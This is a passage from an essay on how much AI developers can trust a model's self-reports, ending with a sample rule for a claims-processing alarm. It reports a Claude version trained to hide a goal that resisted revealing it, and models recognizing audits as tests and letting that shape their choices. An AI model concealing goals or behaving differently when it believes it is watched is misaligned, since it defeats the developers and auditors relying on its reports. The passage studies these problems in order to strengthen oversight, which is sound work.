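That result seems unlikely. VentureBeat describes a version of Claude that Anthropic trained to pursue a hidden goal. The model was reluctant to reveal the goal when asked directly, though researchers found signs of it in the model's activations. Even 30 confessions would leave some doubt, because a goal that arises by accident in training may be harder for a model to admit or notice than one its developer put there.

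Models also increasingly recognize tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, and 32% for Opus 5, that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice. Cheema complains that the company says little about how this awareness changes the model's behavior. Without that information, a developer can't assume that a model's denial in an interview matches what it does in use.

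A safety argument does not have to rely on the model's self-reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues against unknown severe misalignment throughout a model's behavior using experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training the models actually received, and an alignment assessment. The report also includes Claude's own review of the risk assessment. Objections in such a review are useful because staff can check them, but the developer should give the model's approval no weight.

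By contrast, the developer should investigate an admission, even though it could be role-play or confusion, because an unnecessary investigation does little harm compared with releasing a dangerous model. The developer should save the conversation, repeat the question in other settings, and examine the model's activations and training data for anything that could have produced the goal it admitted to. If the investigators find nothing, they should base the release decision on the other evidence. They shouldn't ask the model to withdraw its admission and then count the withdrawal in its favor.

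### A model rule

A written rule should list the permitted uses of a report, so that for any other use people treat the report as absent without further argument. The rule should also name someone who can stop a permitted use immediately. That person's targets shouldn't depend on automating more claims.

The example below is for the insurance alarm, on the figures used so far. Each new use would need its own entry.

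| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| State | Something other than the relevant facts changed the model's decision on a claim |
| Report | The model's reply to "Did anything unusual affect this decision?", in exactly those words |
| Permitted use | A "yes" sends the claim to a checker, who sees neither the reply nor the explanation. A "no" changes nothing |
| Required evidence | With the current model and prompt, at least 20 hits on 100 disturbed claims and no false alarms on 100 ordinary ones, plus an audit showing that at least 1% of live claims are disturbed and that a successful check saves at least $1,000 |
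| Responsible person | The head of claims audit, by name, who can stop the use without anyone's approval |
| Expiry | Twelve months after the test, or immediately if the model, system prompt, question or kinds of claim change |
| All other self-reports | Treated as absent, except that the head of claims audit may order up to 60 checks to investigate a new alarm |
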